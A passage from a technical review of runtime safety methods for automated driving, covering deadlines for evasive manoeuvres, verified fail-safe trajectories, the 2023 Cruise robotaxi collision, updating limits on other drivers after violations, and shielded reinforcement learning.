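The follower passes two deadlines in this example. The first comes at 0.43 s, just before the half-second average shows the violation, when the follower leaves the winning region that the designer computed for braking at 6 m/s². The second comes at 1.54 s, when even braking at 8 m/s² can no longer prevent the crash. The cars are still 10.3 m apart at that moment, but the follower is travelling at 13.8 m/s and the leader at 5.4 m/s.

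Engineers call the time left before the last possible escape the time-to-react. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of such measures, computes it by finding the latest workable start for each manoeuvre and taking the maximum:

time-to-react = max(time-to-brake, time-to-steer, time-to-kickdown)

Kickdown means accelerating hard. Adding a manoeuvre can only move the deadline later, so a follower with a free lane beside it may have more than 1.54 s.

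Checking a few standard manoeuvres can miss a later escape, so in *Worst-case Analysis of the Time-To-React Using Reachable Sets*, Söntges, Koschi and Althoff compute a time after which no escape exists. They use a simplified car that can accelerate at up to 10 m/s² both lengthwise and sideways, which makes it more agile than a real one. Starting from a given moment, the software computes every position and speed that this car could still reach without a collision. If there are none left at the end of the planning period, a real car can't escape either. Once escape is impossible it stays impossible, so the software can find the deadline quickly by repeatedly halving the interval it searches.

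In one scenario, a car travels at 20 m/s on a two-lane road towards a stationary obstacle. The method proves that no escape exists after 0.79 s. A separate planner found an escape path that begins at 0.72 s, so the true deadline for the simplified car is between 0.72 s and 0.79 s.

A designer needs both numbers because a fallback can still try to avoid the collision before 0.72 s, but after 0.79 s it should concentrate on making the impact less severe. The escape path is for the simplified car and needs almost all of its permitted acceleration, so a real car may have to act earlier than 0.72 s.

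Software should distinguish between having to act immediately and being too late to avoid a collision. The review of criticality metrics assigns minus infinity when no manoeuvre avoids the collision. *The Safety Shell* (2023), which describes an architecture for automated cars, computes a similar "last safe intervention time" but sets it to zero in that case. Zero can therefore mean either that the collision is unavoidable or that the car can still avoid it by reacting immediately. Braking is probably right in both situations, but the car should prioritise a path that avoids the collision only if one still exists.

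The search for a deadline must also stop at the first time from which recovery is no longer certified. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) chooses when a robot switches to a recovery controller, and requires the switch to come before the robot first leaves the region where recovery is certified. The robot might drift back into the region later, but the method does not allow waiting for that.

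All these deadlines depend on a prediction of what the other agent will do. The follower has 1.54 s only if the leader keeps braking at 9.5 m/s². If the leader braked at 12 m/s² from the start, the follower would have to brake fully as soon as its reaction time ended. Once the monitor has detected the leader breaking one limit, a designer has little reason to trust another assumption about how hard it will brake, so a cautious designer would treat 1.54 s as an upper estimate.

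Sometimes the hazard appears after the deadline has passed. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) tests whether driving models react to objects inserted into their path. With half a second of warning, braking at up to 8 m/s² could not prevent the collision in 22% of samples in one data set and 28% in the other. At the longer warning times it tested, braking was enough in every sample. The calculation leaves out steering, so a car might have avoided some of those collisions by swerving.

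### What spare margin costs

The follower needs a longer gap to keep its braking reserve. If the designer had relied on braking at 8 m/s² from the start, the required gap would be 10 m, so holding back 2 m/s² adds 8.3 m. For cars 5 m long that all drive at the minimum gap, the longer gap reduces the lane's capacity from 4,800 to about 3,100 cars an hour.

With the same 18.3 m, the designer could instead assume that the leader brakes at up to 12 m/s² and the follower at 8 m/s². That shield would be safe against the 9.5 m/s² leader without a monitor. But it would have to brake at 8 m/s² every time the gap reached its limit, even in ordinary traffic, where such a stop is unpleasant for passengers and dangerous for the driver behind. With a monitor, the shield can keep the same distance, normally brake at 6 m/s², and reserve harder braking for actual violations, but its safety then depends on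 the detection delay.

Many systems keep no time in hand, because their designers want them to interfere as late as possible. Söntges and colleagues explain that a system that assists a human driver should leave the driver in control for as long as an escape exists. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) describes gatekeeper, a filter that computes how long the normal controller can safely continue before a backup must take over:

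T* = sup{T between 0 and the search limit : switching after T is still certified safe}

Gatekeeper leaves the normal controller in charge whenever T* is greater than zero, however small. A designer who expects violations could require T* to exceed the detection delay by some margin, because the violation itself may shorten T*.

In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff also start emergency manoeuvres at the latest possible moment. They ran their software on recordings of the four drives near Munich, treating the human driver's actions as the plan to check. On the drive with the most interventions, the software would have intervened in 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%). Slightly more than half of these interventions were unnecessary, mostly because the software lacked right-of-way rules. The longest unnecessary one lasted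 1.75 s and would have reduced the car's speed by about 30%.

More than half of the justified interventions occurred because the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead. Human drivers evidently do not always keep even the minimum safe distance, so a shield that required several metres more would intervene more often. It would also leave gaps that other cars would probably fill.

Looking further ahead gives earlier warnings but can cause more needless interventions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) varied how many steps ahead its monitor predicted. When there was a fault, the monitor reacted too late if it predicted only one or two steps ahead. In runs without faults, the rate of false rejections rose from 1% with one step to 11% with six, then fell to 2% with eight. The average number of fallbacks per run is a multiple of one sixth at every setting,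 which suggests that each setting was run only six times, so the drop at eight steps may be due to chance.

Assuming the same worst case in every situation can trigger the fallback earlier than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) instead calculates the states from which a backup controller can recover in the vehicle's current circumstances, using data prepared beforehand to keep the computation small. The vehicle stayed within its limit of 1 m sideways deviation, and the backup took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 s. The method worked in simulation without extra margin, but the physical vehicle needed some because its motion differed from the model.

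A designer can also limit the speed. *Perception Simplex* (2022) describes a system that protects a car when its main system fails to detect an obstacle. The paper establishes a safe speed limit of 17.71 m/s and checks it in simulation. Below that speed, the protected car's worst results matched those of an ideal car that brakes fully from the first moment. Lower speed also helps in the two-car example, where a leader that brakes at 9.5 m/s² takes away only 1 m at 10 m/s, compared with 3.9 m at 20 m/s.

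## Falling back to a plan verified in advance

The follower in the two-car example has 1.54 s to detect the violation, choose a response and brake harder. Choosing takes almost no time if the car has already checked a response. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) presents a safety layer based on this idea. The layer sits between the motion planner and the controller that steers and brakes, and it releases a plan only with a fail-safe trajectory attached. This trajectory is a second motion plan that the layer verifies before the car needs it, and it ends in a state where the car remains safe.

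### The planning cycle

The layer repeats four steps in every planning cycle, which lasted 0.6 s in Pek's tests on recorded city traffic:

1. It predicts every position that other road users could reach while keeping to the assumed limits and traffic rules.
2. It finds the last point on the intended path from which an escape certainly exists.
3. From that point, it computes a fail-safe trajectory that avoids all the predicted positions.
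4. If this succeeds in time, it stores the intended path up to that point together with the fail-safe trajectory. If not, the car keeps to the pair it stored last, which means finishing the approved stretch and then following the old fail-safe trajectory.

Pek proves by induction that the car stays safe. It starts parked, and its first fail-safe trajectory is to stay parked. In every later cycle, the layer either verifies a new pair or keeps the old one, which remains valid because its prediction already covered everything the other agents were allowed to do.

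The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the planner, so engineers can change the planner without certifying it again. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff add that the stored trajectory sits in redundant memory, so the car can follow it even if the computer running the safety layer fails. The whole check took 16 milliseconds in one of their two simulated scenes and 14 in the other.

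The layer verifies only the first part of each plan because the predicted positions of the other agents spread with time until they cover the whole road. A plan that can't be verified all at once can often be verified one part at a time, as new measurements rule out some of what they might have done.

### States that stay safe

A trajectory can be free of collisions and still lead to a crash after it ends. In *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek and Althoff compare two overtaking plans, each collision-free for its full 3.5 s. One ends at 10.3 m/s. The other ends 2.7 m further on at 11.1 m/s, and from there the car can no longer stop behind the next vehicle, so it crashes.

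A fail-safe trajectory therefore has to end in what Pek and Althoff call an invariably safe set:

S(t) = {x in F(t) : some control law keeps the car in F(τ) at every later time τ}

Here x is the car's state and F(t) is the set of states without a collision at time t. The computation starts from a state that is easy to recognize as safe, a standstill behind a stopped vehicle. It works backwards in small time steps, each time adding the states from which the car can reach the set without a collision. Unlike the elimination procedure for a winning region, this one begins with too few states and adds safe ones, so stopping early reduces performance but not safety.

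The exact set takes too long to compute on the road, so Pek and Althoff use a smaller set of states in which the car is far enough from the vehicle ahead either to brake behind it or to swerve into a neighbouring lane and keep a safe distance there. Computing this set took less than 0.3 milliseconds in the overtaking scene. The set excluded at most 3.1 m of road that was included in an outer bound containing every safe state.

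A fail-safe trajectory can end with the car at a standstill or following another vehicle at a safe distance under a verified cruise control. A standstill is not acceptable everywhere. At junctions, Pek lets fail-safe trajectories stop the car before or after the crossing area but never in it.

### Tests with a bad planner

In August 2018, Pek ran 127 tests with a BMW 7-series on a fenced site near Maisach, at up to 15 m/s and in weather from heavy rain to sunshine. The stationary obstacles were foam dummies, and the moving cars and pedestrians existed only in software. For some runs, he wrote a planner that produced random, dangerous plans. In one of these runs, the car accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam car. The layer let the car continue for 7 s, then braked it to a standstill directly in front of the dummy. The car avoided the obstacle in all six runs that he describes in detail.

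In simulation, a reinforcement-learning agent drove through ten motorway scenes of about 500 s, each with around 50 other vehicles. It never crashed when the layer limited it to actions that kept it in the safe set, but it crashed in nine of the ten scenes without that limit. The comparison probably overstates the layer's benefit, because the agent seems to have trained with the limit in place and so had little need to learn to avoid collisions.

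These results are good evidence that the layer can contain a bad planner. They provide much less evidence about how it handles other road users who break the assumptions, because the prediction allowed for every simulated cut-in and emergency stop.

### Braking or swerving

Braking distance grows with the square of speed. Moving sideways by a distance d at sideways acceleration a takes a time of √(2d/a). This time doesn't depend on the car's speed, so the distance the car travels along the road while swerving grows only in proportion to speed. The table compares the two distances for a stationary obstacle, ignoring reaction time. It assumes braking at 6 m/s², a lane 3.5 m wide and a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², slightly less than Pek measured when the BMW swerved.

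| Speed | Distance to brake to a stop | Distance to swerve into the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 8.3 m | 13.2 m |
| 15 m/s | 18.8 m | 19.8 m |
| 20 m/s | 33.3 m | 26.5 m |
| 30 m/s | 75.0 m | 39.7 m |

The swerving figures are a little optimistic because they leave out straightening up again.

At high speed, swerving can be the only way to avoid a collision. In one example from Pek and Althoff, a car is travelling at 20 m/s when another cuts in 12 m ahead at 13.5 m/s and then brakes at 8 m/s². Even with no reaction time, the car behind would need a gap of 13.6 m to avoid a collision by braking equally hard. It can still escape to the left lane if it starts within 0.15 s. When Pek and Althoff blocked that lane with an obstacle, the only escape was the hard shoulder. In his thesis, Pek recommends letting automated cars use the hard shoulder in such emergencies, which would require lawmakers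 to refine the traffic rules.

In the two-car example, swerving matters most to a follower with no braking reserve. If the leader brakes at 9.5 m/s², this follower hits it 2.7 s later. Changing lanes takes about 1.3 s, so the follower has to start steering within 1.4 s, and its tyres have to brake and steer at the same time.

A swerve also relies on more people behaving as predicted. In a lane change that Pek reconstructed from Munich traffic, the fail-safe trajectory took the car back into its original lane. This counted as safe only because the prediction assumed the driver behind in that lane would keep his distance.

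### The duty to avoid a crash caused by someone else

Responsibility-sensitive safety has a rule for this situation, the last of its five: "If you can avoid an accident without causing another one, you must do it." Weast gives a car that brakes harder than expected as one of the cases it covers. Normally the model requires only a "proper response", which in the car-following case means braking at no less than an agreed rate until the distance is safe again. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) adds an evasive manoeuvre when the situation is already dangerous and the other driver has not responded properly. The manoeuvre has to meet these conditions:

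- It avoids a collision and ends in a situation that is no longer dangerous, assuming that the other car keeps its present acceleration until it stops.
- It respects the proper response towards every other road user.
- It stays within the model's own limits on acceleration and braking.

If the leader brakes at 9.5 m/s², the follower can meet all three by braking at 8 m/s², provided it starts within the 1.54 s. Braking at 9 m/s² would not meet all three, even if the car were capable of it, because the driver behind also relies on the 8 m/s² limit. If no permitted manoeuvre exists, the rule requires nothing beyond the proper response.

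The car plans the evasive manoeuvre after the violation, so it can take the leader's actual braking into account, but the plan covers only one possible future. The fail-safe trajectory covers every future within the limits, but no others.

### Recovery sets and a calibrated alarm

A fallback may also have to work without the sensors that normal operation needs. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) studies aircraft and drones whose camera software can suddenly fail, for instance in rain. It uses model predictive control, in which the controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. At each step, the paper's controller makes a normal plan and a fallback plan that must begin with the same action, so the rest of the fallback plan is still available if an alarm comes at the next step.

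The fallback has to end in a recovery set, which is a set of states that the machine can stay in under any expected disturbance, using only the sensors that still work. For a drone, it could be every landed position away from a road. In one simulation, a drone that had to cross a road slowed down in front of it until it found a plan for landing on the far side, and then crossed. With another controller, which looked for a landing plan only after the camera had failed, the drone came down on the road.

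The alarm relies on an anomaly score, a number that tends to rise when the camera images look unlike the training data. To set its threshold, Sinha and colleagues record trial runs and note the score at the first fault in each. With 99 recorded faults and a tolerance δ of 5%, the alarm sounds once the score reaches the fifth lowest of them. The chance of missing the first fault in a new run is then at most

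δ + 1/(N + 1) + shift

where N is the number of recorded faults. The last term measures how much the conditions at the first fault differ between the trials and actual use. Without such a difference, the bound here is 6%.

They tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway, with 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing. The rate of missed faults stayed within the bound at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero even at a total risk of 5%. At a total risk of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs where the alarm sounded, the aircraft would have left the runway without the fallback.

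The aircraft can't resume normal operation after an alarm. Scores within a run depend on each other, so Sinha and colleagues calibrate with only the first fault from each run, which gives them independent samples. The guarantee therefore covers only the first fault. If the score later falls, the calibration gives no probability that the camera software has recovered.

The method could in principle calibrate an alarm for violations by other drivers, but the data would be hard to get. A total risk of 5% requires at least 20 recorded first violations, because with fewer, the alarm would have to sound constantly. Drivers also behave differently from place to place, and nobody can usefully bound the shift term without further assumptions.

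### Leaving the fallback

In Pek's method, the car can leave its fail-safe trajectory as soon as the layer verifies a new plan and a fail-safe trajectory for that plan. In a left turn reconstructed from Munich traffic, the layer rejected the planner's path for about three seconds because of an oncoming vehicle and a cyclist. Once the cyclist had passed, it accepted a new path and the car turned ahead of the oncoming traffic.

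Frequent switching is safe under this rule because the layer has verified every piece. In another scene, where a pedestrian crossed the road, a planner that ignored all other road users kept switching in and out of the fallback. It averaged 6.4 m/s, slightly more than the 6.1 m/s of a planner that took them into account.

Responsibility-sensitive safety is similar. A following car may stop braking once the distance is safe again, but *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* forbids a car that has fully stopped from setting off while the situation is still dangerous.

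After a violation, these tests are too weak if the software still uses the old limits. A new plan that assumes braking of at most 8 m/s² may pass even though the leader has just braked at 9.5 m/s². The car should leave the fallback only when it can verify a plan against wider limits that include what it has just observed. A lack of further violations isn't enough, since a leader that has stopped can't brake too hard, whatever its driver is like. The old plan may also be useless by then. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, points out that a failure can leave a robot in a state from which its original plan cannot continue.

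### When the stored plan relies on the broken limit

The old fail-safe trajectory is valid only while other agents stay within their predicted behavior, so a violation can invalidate it just when the car needs it.

Starting the fallback as late as possible makes this worse. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s with a gap of 28.3 m, 10 m more than before. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the follower can safely hold its speed for a full second and then brake at 6 m/s², so the stored plan does that. The leader then brakes at 9.5 m/s².

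| Follower's response | Braking at 6 m/s² starts after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the stored plan | 1.0 s | Hits the leader at 6.9 m/s |
| Keeps verifying new plans against the old limit | 0.87 s | Hits the leader at 4.0 m/s |
| Brakes when the half-second monitor reports | 0.5 s | Stops with 6.1 m to spare |

The car should therefore brake as soon as the monitor reports a broken assumption, even if the stored plan would continue normally for a while. Braking early can only reduce the risk of hitting the car in front. But the car has to check that an earlier swerve is safe before making it, because the neighbouring lane may be occupied now even if it will be free later.

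Some published demonstrations depend on the choice of limits. Pek and colleagues show a car avoiding a pedestrian who crosses on a red light. They say their prediction covers any motion he could make, but they limit his acceleration to 0.6 m/s², which anyone who breaks into a run exceeds. The car was ready for him because they had removed the rule against crossing from the prediction while he was still on the pavement, looking at his phone. They suggest that a separate prediction module could decide when to remove the rule, but it would have to do so in time.

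The end state also depends on an assumption, because a stationary car stays free of collisions only if nobody drives into it. Pek and Althoff accept this and note that the car would not be accountable if another driver ran into the end of a queue. Legal safety is about who is responsible for a collision, so people in a legally safe car can still be hurt.

### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

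A Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco stopped after a collision and then started moving again, with severe consequences. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the events in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned. He warns that parts of the reports are heavily redacted and that they probably show the company in the best possible light.

At 9:29 pm, the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light, with a human-driven Nissan beside it in the lane nearer the centre of the road. After the light turned green, a pedestrian began to cross the far side of the junction against her signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane while it accelerated towards her, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Oncoming traffic then stopped her in the Nissan's lane. The robotaxi's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a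 collision, but its software did not account for one.

| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 9.7 m/s without braking |
| −0.78 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane 6.6 m ahead of it. Braking now would avoid her completely |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | It hits her at 8.3 m/s, and its left front wheel then runs over her |
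| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over with her underneath |
| 5.8 s | It detects wheel slip, which her legs are causing, and begins to slow down |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good |

It dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 3.4 m/s. Without the wheel slip, it might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m).

The robotaxi pulled over because its collision detector had reported a side impact. The lidar, which measures distances with laser light, had almost no view of the area of the impact, and the tracking software had already lost the woman. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, though, and the software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them.

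The car was designed to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman stresses that the risk need not be minimal, despite the name. The robotaxi was already stationary, and moving to a place that is usually safer was the worst thing it could do. A fixed safe stop relies on the car correctly detecting what is around it and under it, which it is likely to fail to do after a collision. A fail-safe trajectory based on limits on how pedestrians walk or run would have had no guarantee either, because those limits don't cover a pedestrian whom another car has thrown into the road.

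A car that always stays put after stopping can block streets and emergency vehicles. Cruise cars had already done this, and Koopman suspects that the resulting criticism encouraged the company to make its cars pull over by themselves. He recommends that after any detected collision, the car wait briefly for remote assistance and not move until its software has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be under the car. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already moving.

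## Widening the broken bound and continuing

After a violation, the car usually still has to share the road with the driver who broke the limit. It can enlarge the adversary model for that driver alone and keep driving under the new limits.

### What changes after each violation

Koschi and Althoff keep a separate set of limits for each road user. In each planning cycle, their software compares each road user's current motion with its limits and loosens any limit that the motion violates.

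| Observed behaviour | Change for that road user |
|---|---|
| Accelerates or brakes above the limit | Limit becomes the measured value plus 0.5 m/s² |
| Exceeds the absolute speed limit of the model | Limit becomes the measured speed plus 0.5 m/s |
| Drives at more than 1.2 times the road's speed limit | Factor becomes the measured multiple plus 0.1 |
| Accelerates harder than the engine rule allows | Engine rule no longer applies |
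| Turns more tightly than the model allows | Steering limit becomes 90°, which removes the constraint |
| Reverses faster than 1 m/s | Ban on reversing no longer applies |
| Takes another road user's priority | Priority rule no longer applies |
| Drives in a lane for oncoming traffic | All lanes become possible |
| Leaves the mapped road | Road boundary no longer applies |

When a numerical limit is broken, the software moves it just past the measured value. It removes other broken rules entirely, except the lane rule, which it loosens in steps. If opening all the lanes still doesn't account for a vehicle's position, the software treats the vehicle as having left the road.

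The software can drop a constraint without recalculating everything else because it computes several sets of positions, each from a few of the constraints, and predicts that the road user will stay where all the sets overlap. Some constraints depend on others, so when a car reverses out of a parking space at 1.5 m/s, the software drops the constraint the car broke, the constraint on turning, and the assumption that the car will keep a safe distance when it merges.

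Once a cyclist leaves the mapped road, the planner can bound his motion only by his acceleration limit. If he is riding at 5 m/s and the limit is 3.5 m/s², then after three seconds he could be anywhere in a circle of radius 15.8 m centred 15 m ahead of his starting point. The circle includes places slightly behind where he started. A planner that has to avoid the whole circle will often find no path past him.

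An update can also widen more than the evidence supports. Koschi and Althoff use one number to limit both braking and acceleration, and the acceleration their engine rule allows scales with that number. If hard braking raises a leader's limit from 8 to 10 m/s², the software also predicts that the leader could accelerate at 3.5 m/s² when travelling at 20 m/s, up from 2.8 m/s², although its engine is no stronger. A designer could avoid this by storing separate limits for braking and acceleration.

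### The buffer, and when to restore a limit

The buffer prevents the next reading from breaking the new limit. Without it, a leader measured at 9.5 m/s² would break the limit again if the next reading were 9.6 m/s².

But a buffer of 0.5 m/s² is small compared with typical sensor noise. If half-second estimates have a standard deviation of 0.57 m/s², about 19% of them will exceed 10 m/s² when the leader brakes at a steady 9.5 m/s². Each of those estimates raises the limit again, so the limit may reflect the largest measurement error instead of the driver's behaviour. The highest limit from the drives near Munich, 15.1 m/s², would require a gap of 30.1 m in the two-car example.

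Koschi and Althoff's update rules only loosen limits, so a designer has to decide when to tighten them again. Some rules are easy to recheck, such as a cyclist's road boundary that was loosened because the map lacked a cycle lane. The software can restore that boundary once the map includes the lane. A braking limit is harder to recheck, because a driver who cruises for ten minutes reveals nothing about how hard he will brake next time. A cautious designer would keep the wider braking limit for as long as the software tracks that car, unless a later check shows that the original reading was wrong. Keeping the limit too wide means leaving some extra distance, but restoring it too early brings back an assumption that the driver has already broken.

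*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) makes a similar choice explicit when engineers update a model with new data. They set a parameter λ according to how much they trust the old data. At λ = 1, the updated model must still allow everything the old one did. At lower values, it can exclude old behaviour as long as it covers the new data. For a model of a driver, λ = 1 would make the wider limit permanent. In Nakamura and Bansal's confidence tracking, trust returns later if the designer sets a higher minimum confidence.

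### The new required gap

Suppose the leader braked briefly at 9.5 m/s² a while ago and now cruises at 20 m/s. The follower is 18.3 m behind at the same speed. The leader's limit has become 9.5 + 0.5 = 10 m/s², so it could now stop within 20²/(2 × 10) = 20 m instead of 25 m. The required gap is therefore

10 + 33.3 − 20 = 23.3 m

and the follower is 5 m short, although neither car has done anything new. If its brakes always take half a second to respond, it is 5 m outside its new winning region. Should the leader brake at 10 m/s² at this moment, the follower will hit it at 7.7 m/s, even if it orders full braking immediately.

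The result depends on what the follower can do:

| Follower's braking | Gap needed, limit 8 m/s² | Gap needed, limit 10 m/s² | At 18.3 m, limit 10 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² after 0.5 s | 18.3 m | 23.3 m | 5 m short |
| 8 m/s² after 0.5 s | 10 m | 15 m | 3.3 m to spare |
| 6 m/s² at once | 8.3 m | 13.3 m | 5 m to spare |

If the verified model includes emergency braking at 8 m/s², 15 m is enough and the follower can continue. The last row applies if the brakes respond immediately and the half-second is only the interval between the shield's decisions. The follower is then still in its winning region, but the shield has to make it brake now.

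Even a follower whose gap is 5 m too short may be in danger only briefly if it orders full braking as soon as the limit changes. For every tenth of a second that the leader keeps cruising, the leader will stop 2 m further on. After a quarter of a second, this makes up the missing 5 m, so only a leader that starts braking at 10 m/s² before then can cause a crash. Once the follower's brakes have worked for about 0.2 s, it has slowed to 18.7 m/s. The gap is large enough for that speed, so the follower can stop braking.

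The situation is worse if the leader is still braking when the limit changes. Half a second after it began to brake at 9.5 m/s², the gap is 17.1 m and the leader is travelling at 15.3 m/s. Under the new limit it could stop in as little as 11.6 m. A follower that starts braking at 6 m/s² then would need 4.6 m more than it has to avoid a collision, while one that brakes at 8 m/s² would have 3.8 m to spare.

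In general, raising the other agent's limit from p to p′ preserves a guarantee only if the current state lies in W(p′), the winning region for limit p′. An agent with a higher limit can still do everything it could do before, so W(p′) is never larger than W(p). At 18.3 m, a follower that can brake at 8 m/s² can cope with a leader whose limit is up to 12 m/s². With the buffer, that means a leader measured braking at up to 11.5 m/s².

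If the state lies outside W(p′), no action is certain to prevent a collision, and the car can only make one less likely or less severe. Koschi and Althoff recommend switching to a mode that reduces severity once a collision is inevitable. If the state lies inside W(p′), the guarantee holds again, but only while the driver respects the new limit.

### Proving a shield for all limits at once

The formula for the required gap includes the leader's braking limit as a variable, so the software can change it from 8 to 10 without a new derivation. A safety proof can also leave its limits as variables. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves a shield safe for all values of its bounds before the shield runs, so the software only fills in the values during operation.

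One of their examples is a train that has to stop before a point e on the track. The controller commands an acceleration u, but the train actually accelerates at θu + φ. The response θ and the disturbance φ are unknown, so the shield uses a lower bound θ_min and an upper bound φ_max. If the hardest braking command is −B, the train is certain to brake at θ_min B − φ_max or harder. As long as this is positive, the loop invariant is

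x + v²/(2(θ_min B − φ_max)) ≤ e

where x is the train's position and v its speed.

Suppose the train travels at 20 m/s and B is 1 m/s². With θ_min = 0.8 and φ_max = 0.2 m/s², the guaranteed braking is only 0.6 m/s², and the train needs 333 m to stop. If observations improve the bounds to 0.95 and 0.05 m/s², the guaranteed braking rises to 0.9 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to 222 m. The controller may then keep the train at full speed for another 111 m.

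Observations are noisy, so the software averages several and adds a margin large enough that the resulting bound is wrong with probability at most ε. With n independent readings and normal errors of standard deviation σ, the margin is σz/√n, where z depends on ε. For σ = 0.1 m/s² and an ε of one in 100 million, z is 5.6. The margin is then 0.56 m/s² with one reading and 0.11 m/s² with 25.

Each new bound uses up part of a safety budget, which is the total probability of failure that the designer accepts. A budget of one in ten million allows ten bounds at one in 100 million each. When the budget runs out, the shield keeps its existing bounds and makes no more updates that depend on noisy readings. Feng and colleagues prove that the system stays safe with a probability of at least one minus the budget, provided that it starts in a state that satisfies the invariant and the world fits the model's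 assumptions.

Budgets for separate runs add up. If every trip has a budget of one in ten million, the bound on the chance of at least one failure in a million trips is 10%.

A learned policy can decide when to use the budget and which readings to combine, but it must not have access to their values. Otherwise it could take many readings and use only the most favourable one. For a similar reason, the software uses each reading in only one control cycle.

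Feng and colleagues trained reinforcement-learning agents with no shield, with a shield that had fixed bounds, and with a shield that updated its bounds. The table gives averages over three training runs for every task except the aircraft task.

| Task | Crashes in training without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward with fixed bounds | Reward with updated bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train carrying goods over a hill | 111 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
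| Train on irregular track with good sensors | 103 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train on smoother track with noisy sensors | 94 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |

Neither shield allowed a crash, and updating the bounds recovered much of the reward lost with the fixed shield. The robot could not learn to cross the river with fixed bounds because its shield never located the bridge. The added computation took less than 15% of the training time. Since the simulations were designed to fit the models, the absence of crashes doesn't show what happens after a violation.

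All these updates tighten the bounds. The software ignores any value looser than the current one, and the proof requires that a tighter bound never makes a safe state unsafe. After a violation, the software has to widen the bound, which can make a safe state unsafe, as it did for the follower. The safety theorem doesn't cover that step. However, the proof already covers the wider bound, so the software only has to insert the new value and check whether the present state satisfies the invariant. If it does, the theorem applies again from that state.

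For the train, a designer can start with a very cautious limit and relax it as evidence comes in, because the train's response to commands is a fixed quantity that measurements can narrow down. This doesn't work for the leader's braking. The driver chooses how hard to brake each time, so an hour of gentle driving sets no upper limit on how hard he will brake next.

### Looking up a precomputed region

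Many games have no simple formula for the winning region, and computing it numerically can take too long to repeat on the road. In *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) compute the regions in advance for a range of limits. They look for the unsafe states, from which the opponent can cause a collision within a given time whatever the controller does.

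One method treats the limit β as part of the state, with β′ = 0 because the limit doesn't change during the game. A neural network learns a function V(x, t, β) that is negative for unsafe states. When the limit changes, the software queries the same network with the new β.

They tested this on two simulated vehicles that both moved at 0.75 m/s. The protected vehicle could turn at up to 5 radians per second, but a fault temporarily halved this limit. Training the network took 75 minutes on one graphics card. When the fault began, the network's output showed that the vehicle's position was already unsafe, so the vehicle started evading immediately and narrowly escaped. With a controller that still used the old region, it continued towards its goal, began evading too late and collided.

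The vehicle that escaped had no guarantee when the fault began, much like the follower that was 5 m short. Updating the region still helped because it made the controller act earlier. But this is a single case, and the escape also depended on the fault clearing in time. The fault also affected the protected vehicle's own steering, whereas a violation changes another agent's limits.

Nakamura and Bansal use the same technique for another driver's steering and acceleration limits. Their network takes a 14-dimensional state, whereas conventional grid methods usually handle about six. A query took 3.7 milliseconds on average, fast enough to update the prediction while driving.

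The network is valid only for the range of limits it was trained on, and Nakamura and Bansal cap acceleration at 10 m/s². If a leader brakes at 12 m/s², the software must detect that the new limit is out of range and not rely on the network's answer. Even within the range, the network only approximates the true region, so Borquez and colleagues' method doesn't provide the kind of proof that Feng and colleagues have. A designer would need some margin near the boundary, where the follower is most likely to be after a limit widens.

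### Letting the learner choose

Justified Speculative Control, which Prebet and colleagues adapted for highway driving, lifts the restrictions on the learner after a violation instead of revising them. Fulton and Platzer (2018) introduced the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*. They argue that once the model is wrong, an action outside the permitted set may be better, and reinforcement learning can find it without an accurate model. They also convert the monitor's yes-or-no result into a number and use it as a reward, to encourage the learner to return to states that the model describes.

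Fulton and Platzer prove that learning is safe as long as the world fits the model. In a simple cruise control simulation, their method found safe behaviour faster than ordinary reinforcement learning in the modelled states. Outside the modelled states, the additional reward reduced the number of unsafe states. They describe these experiments as preliminary.

The argument for free choice is strongest when the equations of motion are wrong, for example if the brakes respond unexpectedly, and much weaker when another driver has broken a single limit. If a leader brakes at 9.5 m/s², the limit of 8 m/s² was too low, but the rest of the model may still be accurate, and braking is still better than accelerating. A shield with a wider limit would still rule out acceleration, whereas Justified Speculative Control would allow it, even though the learner may have little experience of the situation.

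A year later, in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) raised the main objection to their own method, that it gives no formal guarantee once the modelling assumptions fail. Their alternative starts with several verified models, discards each one as soon as an observation contradicts it, and permits only actions that are safe under all the remaining models.

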